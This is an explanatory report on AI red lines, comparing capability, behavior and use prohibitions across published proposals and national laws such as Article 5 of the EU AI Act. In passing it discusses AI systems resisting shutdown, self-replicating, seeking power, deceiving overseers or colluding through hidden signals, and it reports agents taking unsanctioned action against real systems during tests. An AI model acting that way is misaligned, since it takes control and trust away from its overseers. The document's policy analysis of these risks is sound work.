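# Capability, behavior and use prohibitions on AI: how they differ and which risks each suits

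## What are capability, behavior and use prohibitions?

In AI governance, a red line is a prohibition on something its proponents judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The idea comes largely from arms control. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report from an expert workshop, the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than mitigation. Much other regulation instead lets a company proceed once it has assessed a danger and reduced it to a tolerable level.

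Proposals for AI red lines have multiplied since 2023. That September, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called on governments to ban "unallowable behaviors" by AI systems, such as copying themselves or hacking into someone else's computer (Fortune, 2023). In March 2024, scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) drew up a list of red lines in Beijing, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by two civil society organizations, has urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

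Prohibitions on AI differ in what they forbid. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) groups together "use cases, behaviors or capabilities", but rules against each work quite differently. A capability prohibition forbids any system from being able to do a given thing, whether or not it ever does it. A behavior prohibition forbids a system from doing the thing. A use prohibition forbids people and organizations from applying AI to a given purpose, however capable or well-behaved the system is.

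Two other kinds of rule are closely related. An outcome prohibition forbids causing a stated harm with AI, whatever the design or intent. An input or process restriction limits the computing power, data or methods used to build AI. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to prevent activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, even though nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

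### One risk written as three rules

Any of the three main kinds of prohibition can cover AI help with a biological weapon. In the table, a developer is whoever builds an AI model, a deployer is whoever offers or operates a system based on it, and a user is whoever gives that system tasks.

| Kind | The rule | Who could break it | Moment of breach | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No AI system may be able to give a person without expert training substantial help in making a biological weapon. | The developer, and later anyone who adds the ability | When the ability first exists, perhaps midway through training | Tests that try hard to draw the help out |
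| Behavior | No AI system may give anyone such help. | The system, for which a developer or deployer has to answer | When the system hands over the help | A log of the exchange, or a test that reproduces it |
| Use | Nobody may use an AI system to make a biological weapon. | Any person or organization | When someone sets the system to that purpose | Signs of the person's aim, such as messages and purchases |

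A developer can break the capability rule without knowing it, because a model may have the ability before anyone has typed a question. Testers have to look for the ability, which researchers call elicitation, and a test shows only what they manage to bring out. A successful test therefore proves that the model has the ability, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The word "substantial" also needs a baseline, which is usually what a person could already achieve with a library and a search engine. What the model adds to that is called uplift.

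A behavior rule applies to a dated event, but people may disagree about whether that event breaks the rule. A paragraph of microbiology, for example, adds nothing for a reader who already knows it or cannot follow it. In an essay that the blog page *Red Lines* (2025) reproduces with a critic's comments, Russell suggests a test: the user should be no more capable of deploying a weapon after the conversation than before. He concedes that someone might get around such a rule by spreading the questions over several AI systems and staying within the limit on each.

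Whether someone breaks a use prohibition depends on their purpose. A student who reads a dangerous answer out of curiosity has not broken it, but a would-be attacker who gets only nonsense from a weak chatbot arguably has.

A system or a person can break one of these rules without breaking the others. A model that has prohibited knowledge but refuses every request for it breaks only the capability rule. If it answers a curious student, it also breaks the behavior rule, though nobody has misused anything. The same wording can also serve as more than one kind of rule. Under the IDAIS item on weapons, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. A regulator could apply this as a capability rule by measuring uplift before release, and a court could apply it as an outcome rule after an attack.

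### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The difference between the capability rule and the behavior rule rests on the distinction AI testing researchers make between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it "tends to do".

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction mathematically. The standard model of ability in psychological testing gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u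 − θ)), and rescales the product. The chance of success is then high only when θ, now the tendency, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

One example is a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless system takes the third and a timid one takes the first, though both may be good at arithmetic.

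In experiments on six families of language models, propensities that researchers estimated from one set of questions predicted behavior on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone, which supports the distinction. The experiments do not show that anyone can yet measure the tendencies that matter for red lines, because the four they covered were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. Romero and colleagues have since extended the method to 28 propensities, including a need for power. They first checked whether a language model reading 8,374 test questions could identify the range of tendencies that each question was meant to probe. It matched the range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%. This check tested the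 questions and did not measure the tendencies of any AI system.

One success in a test is enough to establish a capability, but judging a behavior requires knowing how often it occurs and how many chances the system has to do it. Suppose a system does a forbidden thing once in 100,000 tasks. About 99 in 100 trials of 1,000 tasks would miss it, yet if the system handled a million tasks a day, it would break the rule about ten times daily. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that tests of propensity often confuse it with capability or trained refusal. A system that does no harm in a test may be disinclined to cause it, unable to cause it or trained to refuse.

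### Models, systems and the people behind them

A rule about AI also has to specify whether it covers models, systems or agents. A model is a large set of numerical parameters produced by training. A system is a model plus whatever people need to run it, such as an interface, filters and stored instructions. An agent is a system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps.

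What a prohibition covers depends on whether it applies to a model or to a system built on that model. A model that produces only text cannot copy itself to another machine, but it might be able to if it had a command line and a set of passwords. A ban on the ability to self-replicate might therefore permit the model but prohibit an agent that someone later builds on it. A system can also be more limited than its model, since a filter can stop the system from answering weapons questions without removing the model's knowledge.

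Whether a rule applies to a model or a system also changes who bears the duty. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, observe that obligations on a model fall on its developer, while obligations on a system can reach a deployer or a company that builds the model into its own product. Of the 52 legal and policy definitions of general-purpose AI that they collected, eight confuse the two, using the word "system" while listing the properties of a model. The confusion does little damage where one company both trains a model and runs the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but it matters when a hospital or a bank deploys a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

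### Three published schemes

The simplest scheme in use has two categories. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written in March 2025 by Russell and other members of its council on the future of AI, divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviors. Uses are ways in which people might misuse AI, and the council cites the European Union's restrictions on AI-based video surveillance as an example. Behaviors are actions that a system must not take, whether or not they serve a human request. For instance, an agent must not spy through webcams, even if doing so would help with a legitimate task. The council says that a good red line is clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but admits that some of its own examples fall short. One is the red line against advice on weapons of mass destruction, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent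 and background knowledge.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's policy website OECD.AI, uses the same two categories and lists public surveillance and impersonation of humans under both. The use prohibition on surveillance bars deployers and users from employing a system for that purpose, even though the system may be capable of it. The behavior prohibition means the system must not conduct surveillance even when instructed to, such as by tracking a neighbor's movements for a user who is worried about security. The overlap is reasonable because the first rule binds deployers and users, while the second binds developers. However, the article words the behavior rule as a requirement that systems be "unable to" conduct public surveillance. Taken literally, that is a capability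 prohibition, which is much harder to meet because an agent that can operate a camera and recognize a face has most of the capabilities needed for surveillance.

Schwab and colleagues dropped the distinction between uses and behaviors when they classified the prohibitions that governments have written, because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies and nearly every law would have fallen under "uses". They instead divided prohibitions into capability, use and outcome, which are enforced differently: capabilities through testing before release, uses through policing of conduct, and outcomes through incident reports and liability. This works well for statutes, but a rule such as "no system may resist being shut down" does not fit neatly into any of the three classes. It concerns neither an ability as such nor anyone's purpose, and a system could break it without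 causing harm. Resistance to shutdown is nonetheless among the things that people who call for red lines worry about most.

### What "behavior" covers

The word "behavior" has at least three meanings in this literature. In the body of the World Economic Forum article, it covers anything the system does, on request or not. A summary line at the top of the article mentions only "harmful autonomous behaviour", which suggests acts that nobody asked for. Schwab and colleagues use the word in a similar sense in their introduction, where they mention behavior that resists correction or shutdown.

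Russell's essay comes closest to stating a principle behind this narrower sense. He writes that forbidden uses involve a human intent to misuse, whereas forbidden behaviors may not, as when a chatbot invents a libel about a real person. But his wording leaves room for forbidden behaviors that do involve such intent, and he counts advice to terrorists on biological weapons as a behavior, both in the essay and in remarks to reporters that China Daily carried in January 2025. The narrow sense appears more often in passing phrases than in definitions.

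The third meaning of "behavior" is capability. The Global Call for AI Red Lines explains behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", and gives as examples the safety policies of AI companies, which are built around levels of capability. The French Center for AI Safety helps to run the same campaign, but its research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, calls such limits "capability red lines".

Whether a behavior prohibition covers acts that a user requested affects who is responsible for them. Suppose a user tells an agent to watch a neighbor through a hacked camera, and it does. On the broad reading, which covers requested acts, the system has broken a rule and its developer may also be responsible. On the narrow reading, which covers only acts nobody requested, this is misuse and the user alone is at fault. The broad reading is easier to enforce, because an inspector can establish that a system broke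 into a camera without first working out who wanted it done. It also means that a requested act can violate both a behavior prohibition and a use prohibition. The clearest violation of a behavior prohibition is still an act nobody requested, since there is no user to blame.

### Before release and after

Rules can apply before a product reaches the market (*ex ante*), through registration, licensing or certification, or punish a breach afterwards (*ex post*), through fines or liability. The World Economic Forum council expects use prohibitions to be mostly *ex post*, like other limits on human conduct. For behavior prohibitions it suggests a mixture, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible prevention would be.

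Opinions differ on how much penalties can achieve. In 2023 Russell proposed that a system that violates a prohibition should leave the market immediately and that its developer should pay 10% of its annual revenue. The OECD.AI article emphasizes proof in advance, arguing that no penalty can deter behavior that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. That argument is hard to answer for this kind of harm, since there may be no court left that could enforce a penalty.

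According to Schwab and colleagues, testers can check a capability before release, whereas enforcement against uses and outcomes has to wait for misconduct or harm. That is broadly right, but an AI system can also break a behavior prohibition before release or gain a capability afterward. Schwab and colleagues cite accounts from July 2026, by the UK AI Security Institute and two developers, of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A model can gain a capability after release when somebody retrains it or connects it to new tools.

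### Questions for sorting a proposed prohibition

Titles are a poor guide to which kind of prohibition a proposal contains, because proposals under the heading "behaviors" may contain any of the kinds above. These questions are a better guide, and the answer to more than one may be yes.

1. Could a developer comply by adding safeguards and carrying on? Then the rule is conditional, and not a red line in the strict sense.
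2. Could a system break the rule while refusing every request? Then it prohibits a capability. "Able to" and "capable of" are the usual signs.
3. Could a system break it by a single act, with nobody having asked? Then it prohibits a behavior.
4. Would an investigator need to know what a person was trying to achieve? Then it prohibits a use.
5. Does a breach exist only once someone has suffered the stated harm? Then it prohibits an outcome.
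6. Could a developer break it while building something harmless, for example by using too much computing power? Then it restricts inputs or process.
7. Does the rule cover the model, the system or the agent, and which person or company has to answer for a breach?

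## Why do published lists of AI red lines mix the three kinds?

Groups that write lists of AI red lines usually start with the dangers they want to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic or a machine that copies itself. They then write a rule for each danger, and some rules prohibit a capability while others prohibit a behavior or a use. Four published lists show this mix.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives ten examples on its website, six under uses and four under behaviors. The Beijing statement by IDAIS lists five red lines, and the World Economic Forum council gives nine examples. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records what 76 experts from 16 countries discussed at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. The document groups 18 red lines into seven domains: manipulation and children's safety, loss of control, cyber-offense,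 weapons of mass destruction, control of critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation, and human rights.

The table sorts each item by its wording, regardless of the heading it appears under. A ban on releasing any system with a certain ability counts as a capability rule, because whether the developer has broken it depends on what the system can do. An "access limit" is a rule about what people may connect an AI system to. The table omits one Athens item, a right to challenge decisions that AI has influenced, because it is not a prohibition.

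| Subject | Global Call | IDAIS | The Future Society (Athens) | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | Capability | Process | Behavior |
| Deceiving overseers or colluding in secret | – | Capability | Capability and behavior | – |
| Gaining power or resources | – | Behavior | Access limit | – |
| Escaping shutdown | Capability | – | – | – |
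| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Capability or behavior | Capability or outcome | Behavior | Behavior |
| Cyberattacks | Capability | Capability | Access limit | Behavior |
| Nuclear launch | Use | – | Capability | – |
| Lethal weapons and physical attacks | Use | – | Use, and a minimum ability | Behavior |
| Control of critical infrastructure | – | – | Use and access limit | – |
| Surveillance | Use | – | Use | Behavior |
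| Posing as a human | Use and behavior | – | – | Behavior |
| Mass persuasion | Capability and use | – | Capability | – |
| Children and vulnerable people | Use | – | Capability and behavior | – |
| Criminal sentences and similar rulings | – | – | Capability | – |
| Personal data | – | – | Input | Behavior |
| Defamation and discrimination | – | – | – | Behavior |

The four lists contain three kinds of rule on self-replication and self-improvement. The Global Call and IDAIS would forbid systems that are able to do these things without human approval, while the World Economic Forum council would forbid the acts themselves. The Athens participants discussed banning a technique, letting a model update its own weights during operation.

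The World Economic Forum list is the only one with rules of a single kind, since all nine forbid something that a system does. However, a few also have features of another kind. The rule on defamation is partly an outcome prohibition because it depends on harm to someone's reputation. The rule on discrimination covers inadvertent bias, which may be detectable only in statistics on many decisions. The council points out that the law on both subjects differs between jurisdictions.

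### Items that resist sorting

The four examples that the Global Call lists under behaviors all forbid developers to release, deploy or develop certain systems, mostly because of what those systems can do. None simply forbids an act by an AI system. This matches the campaign's explanation of behaviors as what AI systems "can do". The wording of each example also affects what developers may do. The cyber example forbids only the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure, so a company could build such an agent and keep it in-house. The self-replication example also covers development, so a company could break it before anyone outside the company had used the system.

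The cyber example is especially hard to place. It is titled "Cyber malicious use" but listed under behaviors, and its wording combines an ability of the system with a decision by the developer. The list of what the ban covers "at minimum" also mixes the kinds. It includes mass social engineering, in which novices would use AI to trick many people into giving up their passwords; attacks that an agent would carry out alone from start to finish; and finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. This last threshold depends partly on the defenders, so a system could cross it without changing if software companies became slower to issue repairs.

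The persuasion example is listed under uses but contains a capability threshold. It would forbid deploying a system only if its persuasive ability demonstrably exceeds that of human experts and someone uses it to manipulate large populations. It would therefore allow an extremely persuasive system that nobody misuses, and also a campaign that manipulates millions of voters with a mediocre one. The Athens version, according to The Future Society, has no condition about use. It would bar the public release of any system that demonstrably can shift beliefs or create emotional attachment on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy. This would stop a dangerous system before anyone misused it, but a developer might also have to withhold an unusually good tutor.

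The Global Call would also forbid developing any system that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control over it. A system might fail this test because it resists shutdown, or merely because its designers never built an off switch. In the comments on the organizers' LessWrong announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, one reader objected that control systems already exist which run independently and never turn off. Another answered that someone can still cut the power. They disagreed because the rule does not specify whether it concerns a system's design or its ability to prevent people from shutting it down.

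The IDAIS statement mixes capability and behavior prohibitions. Under it, no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about the other red lines. On power, however, it prohibits a behavior, since no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". There is a good reason for this difference, whether or not the scientists intended it. Almost any capable agent could gain some power, for instance by earning money, so banning the ability would come close to banning capable agents.

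The behavior rule is hard to apply because of the word "unduly". The OECD.AI article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* raises the case of a system that acquires more computing power to reach a harmless goal its user set. The article suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. An agent that installs a useful program might meet that definition, so regulators would probably also need the article's alternative, a list of special cases. According to the article, self-replication should be easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

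A later summary, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, drops the distinction between power-seeking and the other items. It describes the Beijing lines as prohibiting the development of systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". On this reading, a developer breaks the rule on power-seeking by building a system that could seek power, even if it never does.

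The Beijing statement's wording on deception suggests that the scientists sometimes thought of all the lines as prohibitions on acts. The item concerns a system that misleads people about its "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines. A system that is able to copy itself has already crossed a line against having that capability, so the phrase makes sense only if crossing the line means doing the copying.

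Some of the Athens items are worded as one kind of rule but have the purpose of another. "No AI should be able to define or decide criminal sanctions" is worded as a capability rule, but any chatbot can propose a prison sentence, so it makes more sense as an instruction to courts. The Global Call would forbid people to delegate nuclear launch authority to AI, while the Athens version would prohibit any system "having the capability" to trigger a launch. A system would normally get that capability when somebody connected it to the launch controls, so the two rules would forbid much the same thing. The Athens participants also discussed barring from lethal weapons any system that cannot tell combatants from civilians, which would prohibit a use because the system lacks an ability.

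The Athens list also includes rules against steganography in three of its seven domains, but the rules differ. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Under loss of control, the rule bans AI systems from using hidden signals to collude. Under cyber-offense, it bans deploying any model that shows the capability, and under critical infrastructure it applies only to models that someone is considering for use in that setting. Neither of the two cyber-offense rules forbids a cyberattack.

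### A proposal of a single kind

An October 2025 statement contains only one prohibition, on "the development of superintelligence" (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The ban would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably.

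This is a capability prohibition, which a developer would break by building the system. Because the ban can be lifted under certain conditions, it is not a red line in the strictest sense, but no company could meet those conditions merely by adding safeguards. A signatory writing in Asia Times described it as a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause others had called for in 2023.

The statement is still imprecise. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans, a threshold no one can measure. Even so, a reader can tell who would have to stop doing what.

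The Global Call omits superintelligence from its examples. In the comments on the organizers' announcement, a reader asked why, arguing that bans on particular acts might not restrain a system that far surpassed people. The reply was that the red line on self-improvement applies to the precursors of such a system. The reader then pointed out that companies already use AI to write code and help train other models, and that a person who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions might not slow progress much. The reader suggested limiting measured ability, for example on a benchmark of running small businesses, instead of restricting a research method. That would turn a rule about how developers build AI into a capability prohibition.

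### Possible reasons for the mixture

Some of the confusion arises because the Global Call divides red lines into uses and behaviors, with no heading for capabilities. It therefore put its ban on systems "capable of" replicating themselves under behaviors. Its example of a behavior red line from a company's safety policy is also a capability threshold. In it, OpenAI commits to halting development of models above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

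The lack of a capability heading cannot explain why the lists mix the three kinds. The IDAIS list has no category headings and mixes them. The Future Society's list has a separate capability category and still mixes them, while the World Economic Forum council's list has only use and behavior categories and is nearly all of one kind.

Lists may also mix the three kinds because coalitions combine their members' concerns. The campaign's organizers wanted a wide coalition, and they explained in the comments on their announcement that the word "extinction" would have kept most of the heads of state and organizations from signing. That remark concerns the text of the call, not its examples, but groups do differ in their concerns. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, names biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative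 systems as red lines, and does not mention biological weapons or self-replication. A list that satisfied both this group and the IDAIS scientists would need rules about what governments do with AI as well as what AI systems can do.

A wide coalition can still agree on a rule of one kind. According to the Future of Life Institute, the superintelligence statement had almost 65,000 signatures soon after its release. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Stuart Russell and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both that statement and the Global Call. A coalition is more likely to mix the kinds when it tries to cover many risks at once.

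A third explanation is that the lists' writers were not trying to write finished rules. Their own statements give this the most direct support. The Global Call endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to dialogue between scientists and diplomats. The World Economic Forum council stresses that listing an example does not mean the council wants it in regulation. The Future Society notes that its red lines attracted notable support in discussion groups but not full consensus. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, wrote after the campaign's launch that the next step was to push for concrete red lines, and that he had just run a workshop to prioritize them. This explains why nobody made the wording consistent, but not why persuasion got a capability threshold and surveillance did not.

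Mixing would also make sense if one risk needed several rules. The OECD.AI article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* comes closest to this with its paired rules on surveillance and impersonation. For children, the Athens participants similarly discussed a behavior rule against encouraging self-harm, a capability rule against generating sexual abuse images, and assessments before any child-facing system reaches the market. In the other three lists, however, most risks get a single rule, and its kind varies by risk. Those lists seem to mix kinds mainly because people wrote one rule per risk and expected others to settle the wording.

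### What mixing gains and what it costs

There is a good case for agreeing on the risks first. Governments can agree that nobody should get AI help with a nerve agent, and decide later whether the rule should bind AI developers, companies that deploy their models or would-be attackers. One commenter on the announcement thought negotiators would also like having the lines left open, because they could decide where to set them.

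The Global Call reports that the same six domains came up independently in each of its six workshops: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-offense, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This agreement is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because the workshops belonged to one campaign. Participants in the Athens Roundtable, one of the six workshops, also identified critical infrastructure and human rights.

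Mixing the three kinds makes it unclear who must do what. Suppose a developer concludes from tests that its model could copy itself to another server without approval, then adds a safeguard that reliably prevents this in the finished product. Under the Global Call's wording, the developer has already broken the rule by creating the model. Under the World Economic Forum council's wording, it complies as long as the safeguard holds. Under the Athens wording on self-modification, it complies if the model's weights stay fixed, but a harmless product that learned continually from its users would be illegal.

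This disagreement arose in the discussion under the announcement, where one commenter cited a paper whose title claims that frontier systems have "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Another commenter accepted that the paper showed self-replication to be possible in principle, but argued that current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. A controlled demonstration may be enough to prove a breach if the red line prohibits a capability, but it is only a warning if the red line prohibits a behavior.

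How a red line can be enforced depends on which kind of prohibition it is. The Global Call envisages national licensing and audits, and an international body that checks whether AI systems comply. Inspecting systems would do little to enforce a rule about how people use them. A later statement from the scientists' dialogues, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. A developer can at least try to demonstrate this for its own system's behavior, but it cannot demonstrate that no police force will ever use the system for mass surveillance.

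According to The Future Society, many Athens participants warned that red lines could become "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification. Nobody can design those means until someone decides what they should verify. The Global Call had suggested that states endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026. After the summit, Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was drifting into a void. At the end of July 2026, five months before its deadline for an international agreement, the campaign still endorsed no specific red line on its website.

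## Which kinds have governments put into law?

Governments have prohibited uses of AI far more often than capabilities. Schwab and colleagues searched the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions and found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. None is home to a developer of the most advanced models, so the United States and China are missing. The researchers also excluded defense and national security rules, which governments often don't publish. They coded the rules by provision, normally with one record for each section of a document, to separate prohibitions from other duties in the same law.

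The result is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026. AI models helped extract much of the text, though outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. Some of the 127 prohibitions are not law, because the dataset also covers guidance, ethics principles and unpassed bills.

The choice of countries probably raises the share of use prohibitions. A government with no leading developer on its territory can do little about a model while a foreign company is training it, but it can police the people who use the model within its borders. The ratio of 90 to 24 may therefore not hold for the United States or China. On the other hand, the dataset leaves out general laws that also cover AI. A fraud statute applies to fraud with a cloned voice, but the dataset includes it only if its text explicitly covers AI-generated material.

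### How many bind, and who would notice a breach

Capability prohibitions are weaker in law as well as fewer, as the shares that Schwab and colleagues report show.

| | Use prohibitions | Capability prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 90 | 24 |
| In binding law | About half | A fifth |
| Name a way to detect a breach | About half | Two fifths |

Roughly 45 use prohibitions and five capability prohibitions are binding. Of the 24 capability prohibitions, 19 come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, where prohibitions mostly use "should" and are not binding. In the EU, by contrast, 28 of 29 prohibitions use words such as "shall not".

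No prohibition in the dataset takes effect at a defined level of capability, although some AI companies' own safety policies define such levels. The laws that measure models mostly do so by the computing power used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds two conditions. Both rules impose extra duties, such as assessing risks, without banning the model.

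Absolute bans are the least likely to specify a way to detect breaches. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify none, compared with 56% of all 127 prohibitions, which implies about half of those that are not absolute. Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of instruments that contain the bans. Absolute bans are typically in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation, while conditional bans are mainly in administrative regimes that already have a supervisor.

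Even a named mechanism may be weak. More than half of the prohibitions that have one rely on the regulated party to monitor itself. Only 14%, about eight in the whole dataset, identify anyone else, such as the police in Taiwan or a returning officer in Singapore.

These figures describe what the documents require, not what happens in practice. A criminal statute can work without explaining how the police will find offenders if victims complain, as they can reasonably be expected to when somebody circulates a fake sexual image of them. Nobody would complain about an unreleased model that had become able to help with a nerve agent, so a ban on that capability needs someone whose job is to look for it.

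### Why prohibitions cluster where they do

In the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. The whole dataset contains one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Schwab and colleagues conclude that prohibitions are most common where a country's criminal or online safety law already provided a way to introduce them, and least common where there was no legal precedent.

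The British rules fit this explanation well. All twelve of the United Kingdom's binding provisions on general-purpose AI, including those that are not prohibitions, are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the company that provides the underlying model. Legislators can add AI-generated images to an existing offense in a few words, but to forbid a capability they must decide how to measure it and who may inspect a developer.

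The researchers excluded defense law, where governments may have rules on weapons, and this might explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the researchers treated weapons uplift and loss of control as special cases and included any civilian AI rule that addressed either, even if the document was about AI in general.

Existing rules also differ widely on loss of control. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches, which the table sorts by kind.

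| Source | The rule in outline | Kind | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati ethics documents | AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people | Behavior, or capability if the text says "able to" | Guidance |
| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | Limits on self-replication, and a switch that can stop the system in real time | Capability and design | Mandatory for state agencies |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | A human must approve critical actions that a system would take autonomously | Condition on use | Guidance |
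| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | An obligation on the developer not to proceed | Process | Applies to companies that sign |

The four share no threshold or trigger. An agent that copied itself to a second server and did nothing else would probably exceed the limits in New South Wales. It would not obviously have hurt or deceived anyone. Whether it had broken the Indian rule would depend on whether copying counts as a critical action. Compliance with the EU code would depend on the developer's earlier decision to go ahead. Diplomats who wanted to base an international red line on national practice would therefore have to choose one approach and persuade the other governments to abandon theirs.

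### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The best-known AI prohibitions in force are in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The original version has eight categories. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* lists social scoring and predictive policing based solely on profiling among them. A summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists systems that infer emotions at work or in schools and systems that scrape facial images from the internet. It notes exceptions for law enforcement, such as searching for missing persons. Some of these prohibitions are therefore conditional and would not count as strict red lines.

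Each prohibition that follows the Act's standard formula covers placing a system on the market and putting it into service as well as using it, even though most of the list looks like use prohibitions. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time. A company can therefore break the rule by offering a system that nobody has used yet. Orrick adds that the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices. The formula does not mention development, so a company that trained such a system and kept it in the laboratory would seem to be outside the ban.

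The Act is probably designed this way because it is a form of product safety law, which regulates goods as they reach the market. Its regulators can look at what a company is selling as well as what customers do with it.

The first prohibition on the list, against manipulation, also mixes kinds. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* covers a system that deploys subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behavior, if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The techniques are something the system does, the objective is somebody's purpose, and the effect and the harm are outcomes. A company could break this rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, if its system used a deceptive technique that harmed people.

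The three totals in Schwab and colleagues add up to exactly 127, so each prohibition has only one label. A rule that covers both the sale of a system and its use is counted once, and the totals don't show that it covers both. The law therefore applies earlier in a system's life than the count of 90 use prohibitions suggests.

### Intent in Texas and content in China

The words "or the effect" matter because purpose is difficult to prove. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, known as TRAIGA, relies on tests of intent. Such a rule works like a use prohibition even when it applies to a developer, because investigators have to find out what the developer was trying to achieve, and the obvious evidence would be internal messages and design documents. If a chatbot manipulated its users because of an unintended flaw in its training, the company would not be liable under an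 intent test but might be under the EU's effect test.

One argument for the Texan approach is that an intent test makes it clearer to developers how to stay within the law, because a developer knows its own intentions but cannot foresee every effect of a general-purpose system on millions of people. However, the test is poorly suited to the harms that worry many supporters of red lines, such as a system that resists shutdown against its makers' wishes.

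China's rules on generative AI services govern what a service may produce. They are closer to behavior prohibitions, in the broad sense that includes acts a user asked for. As with other behavior rules, an inspector doesn't need to know what anyone intended, but sees only a sample of the system's answers. The rules also affect how systems are designed, because a company responsible for its system's output must train or filter the system before offering it to the public.

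### A ban that covers design, release and use

The EU's newest use ban is the clearest example of one that extends into design. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

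The regulation sets separate tests for providers, who put a system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it. There are three ways to break the rule:

1. A provider offers a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. No safeguard can make this legal.
2. A provider offers a system for other purposes, but its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. This is illegal only if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, and if producing the material takes no significant technical modification.
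3. A deployer uses any system for the purpose of making such material.

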